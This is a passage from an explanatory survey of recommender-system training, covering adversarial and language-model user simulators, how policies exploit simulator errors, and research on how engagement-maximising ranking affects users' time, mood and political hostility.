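Fitting a simulator to logs replaces some of these assumptions with data. The simplest method is to train a network to predict each logged action from what came before. Its predictions can be accurate individually but still go wrong over a session, because each small error leads to a situation slightly further from anything in the logs.

Adversarial training judges the simulated behaviour as a whole. A second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and simulated behaviour and learns to output the probability $D$ that a sample is real. The simulator earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for real, and the two networks improve in turn. For a sequence of actions $\tau$, the best possible discriminator outputs

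$$D(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{real}}(\tau) + P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}$$

If a sequence is three times as common among real users as among simulated ones, $D$ is 0.75. If the simulator is perfect, $D$ is 0.5 for every sequence and the discriminator does no better than chance.

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A simulated customer arrives with a search request, sees a page of products, and then buys something, turns the page or leaves. One network generates the customers. An ordinary adversarial network mainly produced the most common kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues added a reward for variety and a penalty for departing from the real mix of customers.

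Another network imitates the customers' responses. Because the logs recorded responses to only one search engine, simulated customers trained on them might behave implausibly with a new one. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a simulated search engine alongside the simulated customers. The simulation was meant to spare real customers bad recommendations, but building it required about 400 million records of real shoppers to whom Taobao had shown results under a random policy.

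To test how quickly the simulator went out of date, the researchers built one from a single day's data, trained a policy in it, and tested the policy in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over a random policy shrank with time. A policy trained in a simulator that copied logged actions lost its advantage faster, and after a month did worse than random. However, the later simulators were also built by adversarial training, which may have favoured the adversarial method.

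*Generative Adversarial User Model* uses a reward function, meant to represent what the user wants, as the discriminator. Training adjusts the reward function to score real choices higher than simulated ones, and adjusts the simulated user's clicks to close that gap. The paper proves that, when the simulated user's choices follow the multinomial logit, this training has the same solution as fitting the formula to logged clicks by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method.

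The model's top prediction was right 24% of the time on listening data from Last.fm, compared with 21% for the best rival, but on a set of shopping sessions it was right 53% of the time, compared with 61%. A policy trained on these simulated users got clicks on 77% of slates, compared with 71% for a greedy policy that used the same user model. The test users were simulated by the same kind of model, fitted to 1,000 people whose data was not used in training, so the test could not reveal errors that both models shared.

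Few simulators have been tested online. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024), which uses a language model to play the users, compares seven simulators and lists online tests for only two, Virtual Taobao and RL4RS, which is based on data from a NetEase game. It lists KuaiSim's evaluation as offline. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues rebuilt several rivals on Kuaishou's data, KuaiSim predicted clicks best, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.69 for Virtual Taobao and 0.68 for RecSim. They also report that policies trained with KuaiSim earned more reward, but simulated reward depends on how readily a simulator gives rewards as well as on how accurate it is.

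### A production model as the training environment

In *RecoMind*, Pinterest's engineers turned an existing ranking network into a simulator and tested the result on a video platform. They had trained the network on 700 million sessions to predict whether a user would watch a video, watch it for at least ten seconds, save it, hide it or exit.

In the simulator, the policy picks a video for a user whose starting state comes from the logs. The network predicts the probability of each response, and the simulator counts any response above a threshold, such as 0.5, as having happened. It adds the video and the responses to the user's recent history, and the policy picks another video, until the network predicts that the user exits. With a threshold of 0.5, a response with a predicted probability of 0.6 always happens and one with 0.4 never does, so the simulated users are more predictable than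 real ones.

The policy's reward is the predicted probability of a save rather than the thresholded response, because rewards of 0 or 1 proved too noisy to learn from. The policy's network starts as a copy of the production model, so it already recommends sensibly when training begins. The discount factor is 0.75, so the policy looks ahead by only a few videos. That discount factor is just too low to make a recommender prefer B in the first section's example of A and B.

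The engineers then compared the policy with a greedy ranker on 40 million users. Both were meant to earn saves, but the greedy ranker counted only the next one.

| Change compared with the greedy ranker | In the simulator | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least ten seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

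The simulator predicted the direction of every change that the engineers reported from the live test, which is good evidence that it was useful. It was less accurate about size, underestimating the rise in viewing threefold and overestimating the rise in saves. Saves grew faster than viewing in the simulator but more slowly among real users, whose saves per video watched fell by nearly 5%. If a save indicates real interest, as *RecoMind* assumes, people watched more videos but found a smaller share of them worth keeping. The gain over an ordinary production ranker might also be smaller, because the baseline considered only saves, which is simpler than the weighted scores that many platforms use.

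### How a policy exploits the simulator's mistakes

Every simulator overestimates some responses and underestimates others. These errors would cancel out if a policy chose items at random, but training steers the policy towards items with the highest predicted reward, which are more likely to be overestimated.

Suppose a thousand videos all have a true click probability of 10%, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by 2 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the thousand estimates will be about 16.5%. The policy learns to show that video because its predicted click rate is the highest, but only 10% of users click. This error grows with the number of videos the policy can choose from. With only ten, the highest estimate would be about 13%.

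Simulator errors do more harm when the policy is trained on sequences of recommendations. If the simulator wrongly predicts that users who have just watched five horror trailers will click on anything, temporal-difference learning passes the false value back to the earlier trailers, and the policy learns to steer users towards that state from several steps away. Such overestimates are most likely where the logs contain few examples, and a policy searching for improvements will try things that the old recommender rarely did. Underestimates do less visible harm, because the policy avoids the underrated items and so never collects the evidence that would correct the estimates.

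Shi and colleagues found that their simulator, Virtual Taobao, was most accurate for policies similar to the one that had produced the logs, but such policies offer little improvement over it. A powerful learning algorithm easily found policies that did well in the simulator and badly on the real Taobao site.

Their countermeasure makes unusual actions less rewarding. The search engine's action is a list of numbers, $a$, that determines how it ranks products, and in most of the logged actions these numbers were small. They replaced the reward $r$ with

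$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \rho \max(\|a\| - \mu,\, 0)}$$

where $\|a\|$ is the overall size of the action and $\mu$ is the size above which the penalty starts. They set $\rho$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.01. An action of size 0.51 therefore has its reward divided by 1.5, and one of size 1.01 has it halved. Size is a crude measure of familiarity, because a small action can still be unlike anything in the logs. Shi and colleagues used it because they assumed that the policy behind the logs would usually be unavailable for a direct comparison.

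In live tests, policies trained with the penalty always led to more sales than policies trained without it. The penalised policy also beat two supervised models trained to imitate rankings that had led to purchases, and raised revenue by more than 2%. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages it showed them, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the supervised models. So a policy trained in simulation can work on real shoppers, at least when success is measured by sales.

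Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, use a discriminator to discourage the policy from relying on implausible simulated sessions. They multiply each simulated reward by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the session is real, so a purchase in a session with a probability of 0.1 counts for a tenth of its full reward. This works only for errors that the discriminator can detect.

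*RecoMind* relies on what its developers call "implicit conservatism". The production model supplies the reward, so the policy should stay close to that model's preferences and hence to the platform's existing behaviour. That may prevent drastic changes, but it offers little protection against the model's own errors, because a policy that follows the model's preferences will also favour the videos it overrates. Ie, Hsu and colleagues suggest the easier check of training a policy on users who follow one choice model and testing it on users who follow another. SlateQ still beat myopic policies when its developers did this in RecSim.

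### Users whose tastes never change

A simulator can predict clicks accurately and still leave out the recommender's effect on what people want. In Virtual Taobao, a customer's characteristics stay the same until she buys something or leaves, and then the simulator draws a new customer. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises this design because nothing the search engine does affects the customer's next round. RecSim allows the same simplification, but both it and SARDINE can also let users' interests drift.

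KuaiSim and *RecoMind* fall in between. The user's profile, or the summary of her interests, stays fixed during a session, but her recent history grows and changes the predictions. If she clicks on three videos about knives, the simulator may predict that she'll click on a fourth. In the logs, people who watched three such videos often liked knives already, but the videos may also have made some people more interested. Both explanations fit the same prediction, and a simulator trained only to predict responses can do so without distinguishing them.

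Simulated users with fixed tastes limit what a simulation can show about safety. A policy can't increase its reward by changing these users' tastes, so it has no incentive to learn how. The same policy may still change real people's tastes after launch through what it shows them, and testing on the simulated users could not reveal this.

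## Language models as simulated users

A language model can simulate a user whose tastes develop. Developers describe a person to the model and show it recommendations, and it answers as that person might, with a choice, a complaint or a question. Because it has learned about products and people from a vast amount of text, it can respond to items that don't appear in any log. Much recent research examines whether real users would respond the same way.

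### One user and one recommendation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, built thousands of simulated users from the histories of Amazon reviewers. Before the simulation starts, a language model reads each reviewer's history and writes a first-person profile of their interests, habits and reasons for buying. If a reviewer had bought a fountain pen, ink and several notebooks, the profile might describe someone who writes by hand every day and will pay more for good paper.

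The recommender then offers her five products: a heavy-paper notebook, a box of ballpoints, a stapler, a desk lamp and some printer paper. A program assembles a prompt from her profile, her latest choices with a reason for each, and descriptions of the five products. The prompt also lists the products' exact identifiers, because language models sometimes invent products. The model returns one identifier and a written reason. It might choose the notebook, for example, because ink won't bleed through the heavy paper. The program adds the notebook to her history, and the recommender retrains on everyone's choices before the next round. Every five rounds, the model rewrites her profile using her whole history, so her tastes can change.

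This simulated user can't reject all five items, because the program requires her to pick one. She is also more predictable than a person. The model always gives its most probable answer, so it picks the notebook every time, even if the notebook is only slightly more probable than the lamp. The written reason helps keep later choices consistent, but it may not describe what determined the choice.

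*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextSim, a simulator that gives each user a simulated daily schedule, which determines when she opens the app, where she is and how much she can spend. The language model marks each item as worth watching or skipping, and estimates her fatigue, curiosity and boredom. It then chooses an action, such as clicking, turning the page or leaving.

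### Prompted and fine-tuned users

The simulated user in the Amazon example is a prompted simulator, meaning a general-purpose model given instructions. Developers can build one in an afternoon, but its behaviour comes mostly from the model's original training, which rewarded it for being a helpful assistant. A fine-tuned simulator is trained further on what real users did. As a middle option, developers can leave the model unchanged and put a few real conversations in the prompt as examples.

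Logs rarely record why people acted, so to fine-tune ContextSim, Bougie and colleagues had a language model write a plausible explanation for each logged action, then trained a small model to produce such explanations. On recorded shopping sessions, the small model predicted the exact next action 35% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4.1 with a prompt. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the comparison shows that a small model trained on behaviour can beat a larger one that is only given instructions.

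*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session, while the student sees only the current page and what came before. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each word towards the teacher's. The summary leaves out specific products and actions, so the student learns what this kind of shopper tends to do instead of copying an answer.

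### A shopper who answers back

Recommenders can be trained through conversations with simulated users. *SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a shopping assistant this way, using a small language model with about four billion parameters. After the user's opening request, the assistant can search the catalogue, read an item's full description, look up a summary of the user's past preferences, ask a question or recommend something. A larger model plays the user. It is given a description of what the user needs but isn't told which products count as correct, because simulators given the answer tend to reveal it. If the assistant recommends the wrong item, the simulated user explains what it lacks and the assistant can try again.

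For each request, the assistant runs through eight sessions. The reward for a session depends on whether the final recommendation is a correct product and on how high the assistant's best search ranked the correct products. The assistant also earns credit for using its tools and loses credit for repeating a failed search or talking too long. The algorithm compares the eight rewards, as OneRec's does, and makes the decisions from the better sessions more likely. If the correct product hasn't come up after two user turns, the program adds it to the search results, in training only, so that the assistant can still practise recognising it.

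The share of sessions that ended with a correct recommendation rose from 21.2% to 24.1% on ESCI, a product-search benchmark, and from 8.3% to 9.8% on a second benchmark with more complex requests. The trained assistant's searches also ranked correct products slightly higher than those of much larger models without this training. But it was still worse than one of those models, Kimi-K2.6, at choosing which product to recommend. Kimi-K2.6 recommended a correct product in 40% of sessions on ESCI and 16% on the second benchmark.

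The conversations helped only a little. When its first recommendation was wrong, the trained assistant went on to find a correct product 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% before training. The choice of simulated user mattered almost as much as the training. The ESCI success rate rose from 24.1% to 26.4% when a different model, GLM-5.1, played the user during testing, with no change to the assistant. When the small model played both roles in training, it scored lower on search in the harder benchmark than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the assistant on real shoppers.

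### A critic that disappears at launch

*More Than a Score* introduces VerRec, a method that uses a simulated user only during training, to criticise recommendations. The recommender first proposes eight items for a user by generating item codes. A language model, acting as the user, reads her recent ratings, summaries of what she liked and disliked, and other people's reviews of each item. It then writes the star rating and review that she might give each one. The recommender reads each review and proposes a replacement for the item.

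In one example, the user has read *The Hobbit* and two Harry Potter books, and the recommender proposes *Twilight*. The simulated user gives it two stars and asks for "less romance and more adventure". The recommender then uses this comment to propose *The Lightning Thief*, since the low score alone would not show what kind of book to try next.

The reward, however, depends on the user's log, not on the criticism. Each of the sixteen proposals earns 1 if it is exactly the item that the user chose next, so *The Lightning Thief* earns a reward only if she chose it next. Wrong items receive a penalty, which is largest for those that the recommender considered most probable. The algorithm trains the recommender to produce successful replacements from the user's history alone, so the recommender no longer needs the reviews.

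VerRec put the user's next item in its top ten more often than ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model did, but training took 47% longer. The rate was 5.3% instead of 4.8% for phone accessories, 2.8% instead of 2.5% for baby products, and 6.2% instead of 5.9% for books. The reviews have to fit the user. The recommender did worse with reviews written for a different user of the same item than with no reviews. With reviews that said only "I like it" or "I do not like it", it did about as well as with no reviews, so the benefit came from the detail.

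In both SimRec and VerRec, the simulated user influences what the recommender tries, but a fixed record of correct items determines whether it succeeds. The recommender therefore has much less opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors than it would if simulated approval were the reward, as it is for some chatbots. The drawback is that recommending a book a real user would have loved but never came across counts as a mistake.

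### Too agreeable and too alike

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (Yoon, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of simulated users with real people, though the models it tested are now obsolete. The researchers asked simulated users to name films to talk about and measured the variety of the answers by their entropy. The choices of real IMDB reviewers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 6,250 films. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was about 39 films when it was given only a surname and a title such as "Ms.", and about 385 when it was given some of a real reviewer's history.

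The simulated users were also too positive. When Yoon and colleagues asked them whether they had liked various well-known films, one model answered yes every time. GPT-4's approval rates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the films' real average ratings. Telling each simulated user how picky to be raised the correlation to 0.75, which suggested that better prompts might solve the problem.

Later work makes this look doubtful. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About a fifth of the tasks used a deliberately bad recommender that misinterpreted requests and went off topic. The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first used only a prompt, the second was also given three similar real conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned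 on the data.

A discriminator trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and it gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.4% of being human. A classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. A language model without this training was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. This casts doubt on the high scores for human-likeness that language models acting as judges have given some simulators, including ContextSim.

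Sounding artificial matters less if the simulated user reacts to recommendations as people do. Meshi and colleagues tested simulators' reactions by having ones that had learned only from conversations with the good recommender talk to the bad one. Both simulators that used real conversations became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The simulator with only a prompt adapted less realistically, even though the prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed.

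Simulated users are agreeable outside shopping as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on 165 tasks that users carry out with help from an AI agent. The simulators cooperated too readily, wrote in much the same style and showed little realistic frustration. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, and the agents succeeded more often with them.

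The participants in that study were carrying out assigned tasks, so they were not really deciding whether to continue. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the conversation so far and asked it for the customer's next message. A second language model classified the simulated and real messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

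The simulator was accurate for people who eventually bought. For those who didn't, it was far too hopeful:

| Next message from customers who did not buy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |

Real customers said they were busy and went quiet, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested cut the average error to a fifth, but mostly by making future buyers too reluctant. The gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers barely changed, so a prompt can make simulated users less agreeable on average without making the right ones leave. Chen attributes this to training that rewards language models for being engaged and helpful, and to training data with few examples of people losing interest.

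Developers often give a simulated user one set of traits for what she likes and another for how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) finds that the browsing trait also changes what she likes and distorts the satisfaction scores. A recommender could appear to satisfy its users better merely because the developers described them as more active.

### Ranking policies without matching people

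A common reply is that simulated users don't have to be realistic, as long as they rank recommenders in the right order. If policy 2 does better than policy 1 with real users, it should also do better with simulated ones:

$$M(\pi_1, U) < M(\pi_2, U) \implies M(\pi_1, U^*) < M(\pi_2, U^*)$$

Here $M$ is a measure of performance, $U$ is the real users and $U^*$ the simulated ones. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, point out that this condition is weak. Suppose two systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. A simulator that gives them 0.15 and 0.25 satisfies the condition, but so does one that gives them 0.05 and 0.8. A company that relied on the second simulator would spend far too much on a small improvement.

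The reply works when a simulator's errors affect all policies equally. Suppose a gentle approach keeps 50% of real customers considering a purchase and a sales pitch keeps 45%. A simulator that adds ten percentage points to both still ranks them correctly. But Chen found that 75% of simulated customers were considering a purchase after a pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. Unless the simulator exaggerates the effect of the gentle approach almost as much, it will rank the pitch first, because agreeable simulated users tolerate tactics that would annoy real ones.

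Some simulators have nevertheless ranked real policies usefully. Bougie and colleagues ran ContextSim on 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, and its estimates of how many pages people visited correlated better with the real results than earlier simulators' estimates did. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulator by the same team. A simulator that correlates well with results across many tests can still rank the wrong option first in a particular test, especially when the options are close.

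Bougie and colleagues also used ContextSim to choose the settings of a live recommender. With those settings, users liked more items and their average satisfaction score was 4.24, compared with 3.82 under the original settings and 3.86 under settings chosen by a standard offline measure. This is the most encouraging evidence so far, though the published comparison does not report margins of error or the length of the trial. The simulated A/B tests in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) are much less informative. The simulated users preferred popular items to random ones, and modern models' recommendations to both, but offline evaluation had already ranked them in that order, and the comparison included no live users.

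Zhao, Tang and colleagues set simulators the harder test of reproducing the size of an effect. Their data covers 64,729 sessions on one of Asia's largest shopping platforms, along with an A/B test of two recommendation policies. Their own fine-tuned simulator came closer to the real difference between the policies than the others they compared, but a single A/B test can't establish which simulator is best in general.

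A simulator used for evaluation can be judged by how well it ranks existing policies. Training, however, searches for new policies and will find ones that the simulator wrongly favours. Bernard and Balog therefore argue that training requires simulated users to behave like real ones. They also found cases in which the simulator that behaved more like real users predicted a system's performance less accurately, so a good simulator for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

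### Do generative recommenders narrow what people see?

A recommender that learns from choices among its own recommendations may show each user a narrower range of items over time. Yang and colleagues used their simulated Amazon shoppers to study whether generating item codes increases or reduces this narrowing, which is hard to test on real people. They ran 15 rounds with about 4,900 users of office products and 19,400 users of toys. Two of the four recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, score individual items, while TIGER and a version of OneRec generate codes. None of them used reinforcement learning.

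In most cases the range of product categories on each user's list shrank, but it generally shrank more slowly with the generative recommenders. Yang and colleagues conclude that these are less prone to narrowing. Their other measures give a less tidy picture:

| Recommender | Overlap between users' lists at the end, office products | Overlap at the end, toys | Concentration on a few products, toys (start to end) |
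|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Two lists of five items have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two. For office products, two SASRec users typically shared nearly two items out of five, while OneRec users shared fewer than one. But for toys, OneRec finished with the most overlap of the four recommenders. The concentration measure is 0 when all products get equal exposure and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. On toys, both generative recommenders concentrated exposure more than the others throughout, although the others' scores were rising towards theirs.

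Generative recommenders can also come to rely on fewer of the first codes, which stand for broad groups of products, and these measures do not detect that narrowing. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Larger versions of OneRec kept using more of their codes than smaller versions did on the toys dataset, the only one for which Yang and colleagues report this comparison in detail.

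The experiment can't establish how fast or how far real people's feeds narrow. Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour and ran each setting only once. Every user had to choose one of five recommended products in every round, so the recommenders never learned from anything a user had found elsewhere. If these users share the preference for popular items that Yoon and colleagues found, their choices will have added to the concentration. A language model also rewrote the users' profiles, so changes in those profiles aren't evidence that real tastes would have changed in the same way.

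The comparison between recommenders is more trustworthy than the absolute figures because all four faced the same simulated users, but bias in those users can still favour one kind of recommender. For example, TIGER builds its codes from product descriptions, and a language model that chooses by reading descriptions may respond to its lists differently from a shopper who looks at pictures and prices. The slower loss of variety is a reasonable hypothesis to test on a live service. The claim that generative recommenders make users' feeds less alike is weaker, since both did so on office products but only TIGER did on toys.

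## What maximising engagement does to users

A policy rewarded for engagement learns to keep people watching, whether or not this serves them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, shows when engagement is a good guide to what users value. The paper, which is the source of the earlier example of a user with an impulsive self and a deliberate one, assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. Any harm in the model therefore comes from the platform misreading behaviour, and would remain even if it had no advertising to sell.

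### Two selves in one session

In the earlier example, $q$ was the probability that the deliberate self still wants more after a video, and $p$ the probability that the impulsive self continues regardless. The paper calls $q$ the span and $p$ the moreishness of the videos. While the deliberate self is interested, each video is worth $\bar{v}$ to the user on average. For every video she watches, she gives up $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

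She gets something out of $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, then watches another $p/(1-p)$ before she manages to leave. Her expected session length, $T$, and the expected value of the session to her deliberate self, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The unwanted videos add to $T$ and subtract from $S$. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

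Suppose $\bar{v}$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.5, and the platform can vary only $p$, for example by choosing videos that end on a cliffhanger.

| Moreishness, $p$ | Videos watched, $T$ | Value to the deliberate self, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she no longer opens the app) | 0 |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions triple in length and lose all their value to the user. The paper proves that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. With any further increase she goes "cold turkey", so the platform's data would show engagement improving with every change until she abruptly quit.

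Moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. If raising $p$ from 0 to 1 also added 2 to the average value of a video, the user would do best at $p = 0.5$, where she watches three videos and the session is worth 5. Engagement would peak at a $p$ of about 0.88, where she watches nine or ten videos and the session is again worth nothing. Increasing engagement would therefore benefit her only up to three videos, and it would be impossible to identify that point from session lengths alone.

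### When behaviour does reveal what people want

Defenders of engagement as a reward usually argue that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. On this view, an hour of watching is better evidence than a survey answer because the user gives up whatever else she could have done in that hour, while answering a survey takes almost no time or effort.

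The model supports this defence when $p$ is 0 and videos are equally valuable. The deliberate self then makes every decision, and the user watches for longer only because she is interested for longer. Engagement is also a good guide if no video is very moreish and all are worth about the same. Suppose moreishness is never above $\alpha$ and the average value of a video always lies within $\beta$ of some figure $v_0$. Compared with the best the platform could do for her, maximising engagement then costs the user at most

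$$2\beta T^* + \frac{\alpha(v_0 + \beta)}{1 - \alpha}$$

where $T^*$ is the length of the session that would be best for her. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, $v_0$ is 3, and her best session is five videos worth about 10 in total, she loses at most 1.3.

The condition about equal value matters even for a user with perfect self-control. Suppose one cooking course teaches her what she came for in two videos worth 3 each, and another spreads the material over five videos worth 1.5 each. After subtracting 1 per video for her time, the short course is worth 4 and the long one 2.5, but the long one produces more engagement.

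A weaker version of the defence holds even when videos are moreish. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back gets at least as much from it as from staying away. This does not show that the app's ranking is good for her. And if she opens the app out of habit, which the model leaves out, her return may not even show that the app is worth having.

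A platform could find out whether users' impulse to continue tends to outlast their interest ($p > q$) by asking them how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. The model predicts that, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction falls with length if the impulse tends to last longer and rises with length if the interest does.

### Effects of ranking and effects of use

A person might feel worse after an evening on social media because of how the platform ranked the posts, or because she spent the evening on her phone. Experiments can separate these causes only if they vary one and hold the other constant, so their design determines which harms researchers can find.

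| What researchers do | Harms they can detect | Harms they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare posts from two feeds and ask users about each post | Ranking that favours posts people dislike or find upsetting | Lasting changes in mood, views or habits |
| Randomly assign people to different feeds for several weeks | Effects of ranking on each person's use, mood and views | Harms common to both feeds, and effects on what everyone else posts |
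| Help or pay people to use their phones less | Use beyond what people would choose in advance, and effects of use on wellbeing | Whether ranking is responsible |
| Change one part of the feed, then track use and recommendations | Side effects that appear as the recommender learns | Whether users are better or worse off, unless someone asks them |

None of these designs compares reinforcement learning with ordinary ranking. The resulting evidence bears on engagement as a goal, whichever algorithm pursues it.

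### How much use people would rather avoid

The two-selves model implies that people would accept help in restraining themselves. To test this, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used an app to record their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who reached a limit usually couldn't lift it on impulse. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. This is hard to reconcile with a strict revealed-preference view,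 because the tool only removes options.

The economists also offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using less now evidently reduces the desire to use more later, which economists call habit formation. Participants predicted this lasting effect accurately. But they cut down very little in the three weeks between learning about the payments and the start of the payments, as if they weren't acting on what they knew about their own habits.

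Allcott and colleagues put the two results into a model of habit and self-control and estimate that lack of self-control accounts for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, while the rest depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. Participants vary widely around this average, from under 10 minutes a day for 22% of them to over 100 minutes for 13% (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*, Brookings Institution policy brief).

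The effects on wellbeing were small. The payments improved an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary. The limits improved it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the improvement came from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The brief cites similar gains from giving up a platform altogether, with 0.09 from four weeks without Facebook and, in a later study, about 0.05 from an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram.

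The brief also contains the strongest figures for the opposing view. It estimates that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, but that a single social media platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. People can therefore use a product more than they would like and still be much better off than without it, as in the middle rows of the two-selves table.

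These estimates come from an experiment on volunteers with an average age of 34, conducted early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits and expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Weighting the sample to resemble the US population raises the estimated effect of poor self-control. The experiment can't separate overuse caused by ranking from overuse caused by notifications, friends or boredom, a distinction that matters in lawsuits over addictive design.

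### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of ranking by comparing two feeds for the same people, which controls for their choice of whom to follow. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

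The table gives the differences between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that ranking selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Ranking left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected those three negative emotions to fall, on the assumption that people return to a platform that cheers them up.

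These results offer some support for revealed preference for tweets in general, since people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, but they contradict it for political tweets. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, but users said they wanted fewer political tweets of the kind it selected.

Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets for each user according to whether she had said she wanted more like them. The new feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards her opponents. The result might differ with a larger pool of tweets. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, a step towards ranking for societal objectives,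 avoided much of the problem.

The audit captured reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether the ill feeling lasted. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm has also changed since then. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, while the code X published in January 2026 predicts 15.

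### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

If an engagement-ranked feed makes people more hostile, taking it away might make them less so. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. They moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for up to three months and left the rest with the usual algorithm. The trial covered 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

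People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and reacted to fewer posts, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Engagement ranking had apparently been showing people more uncivil content, but less from untrustworthy sources, than a chronological feed would have.

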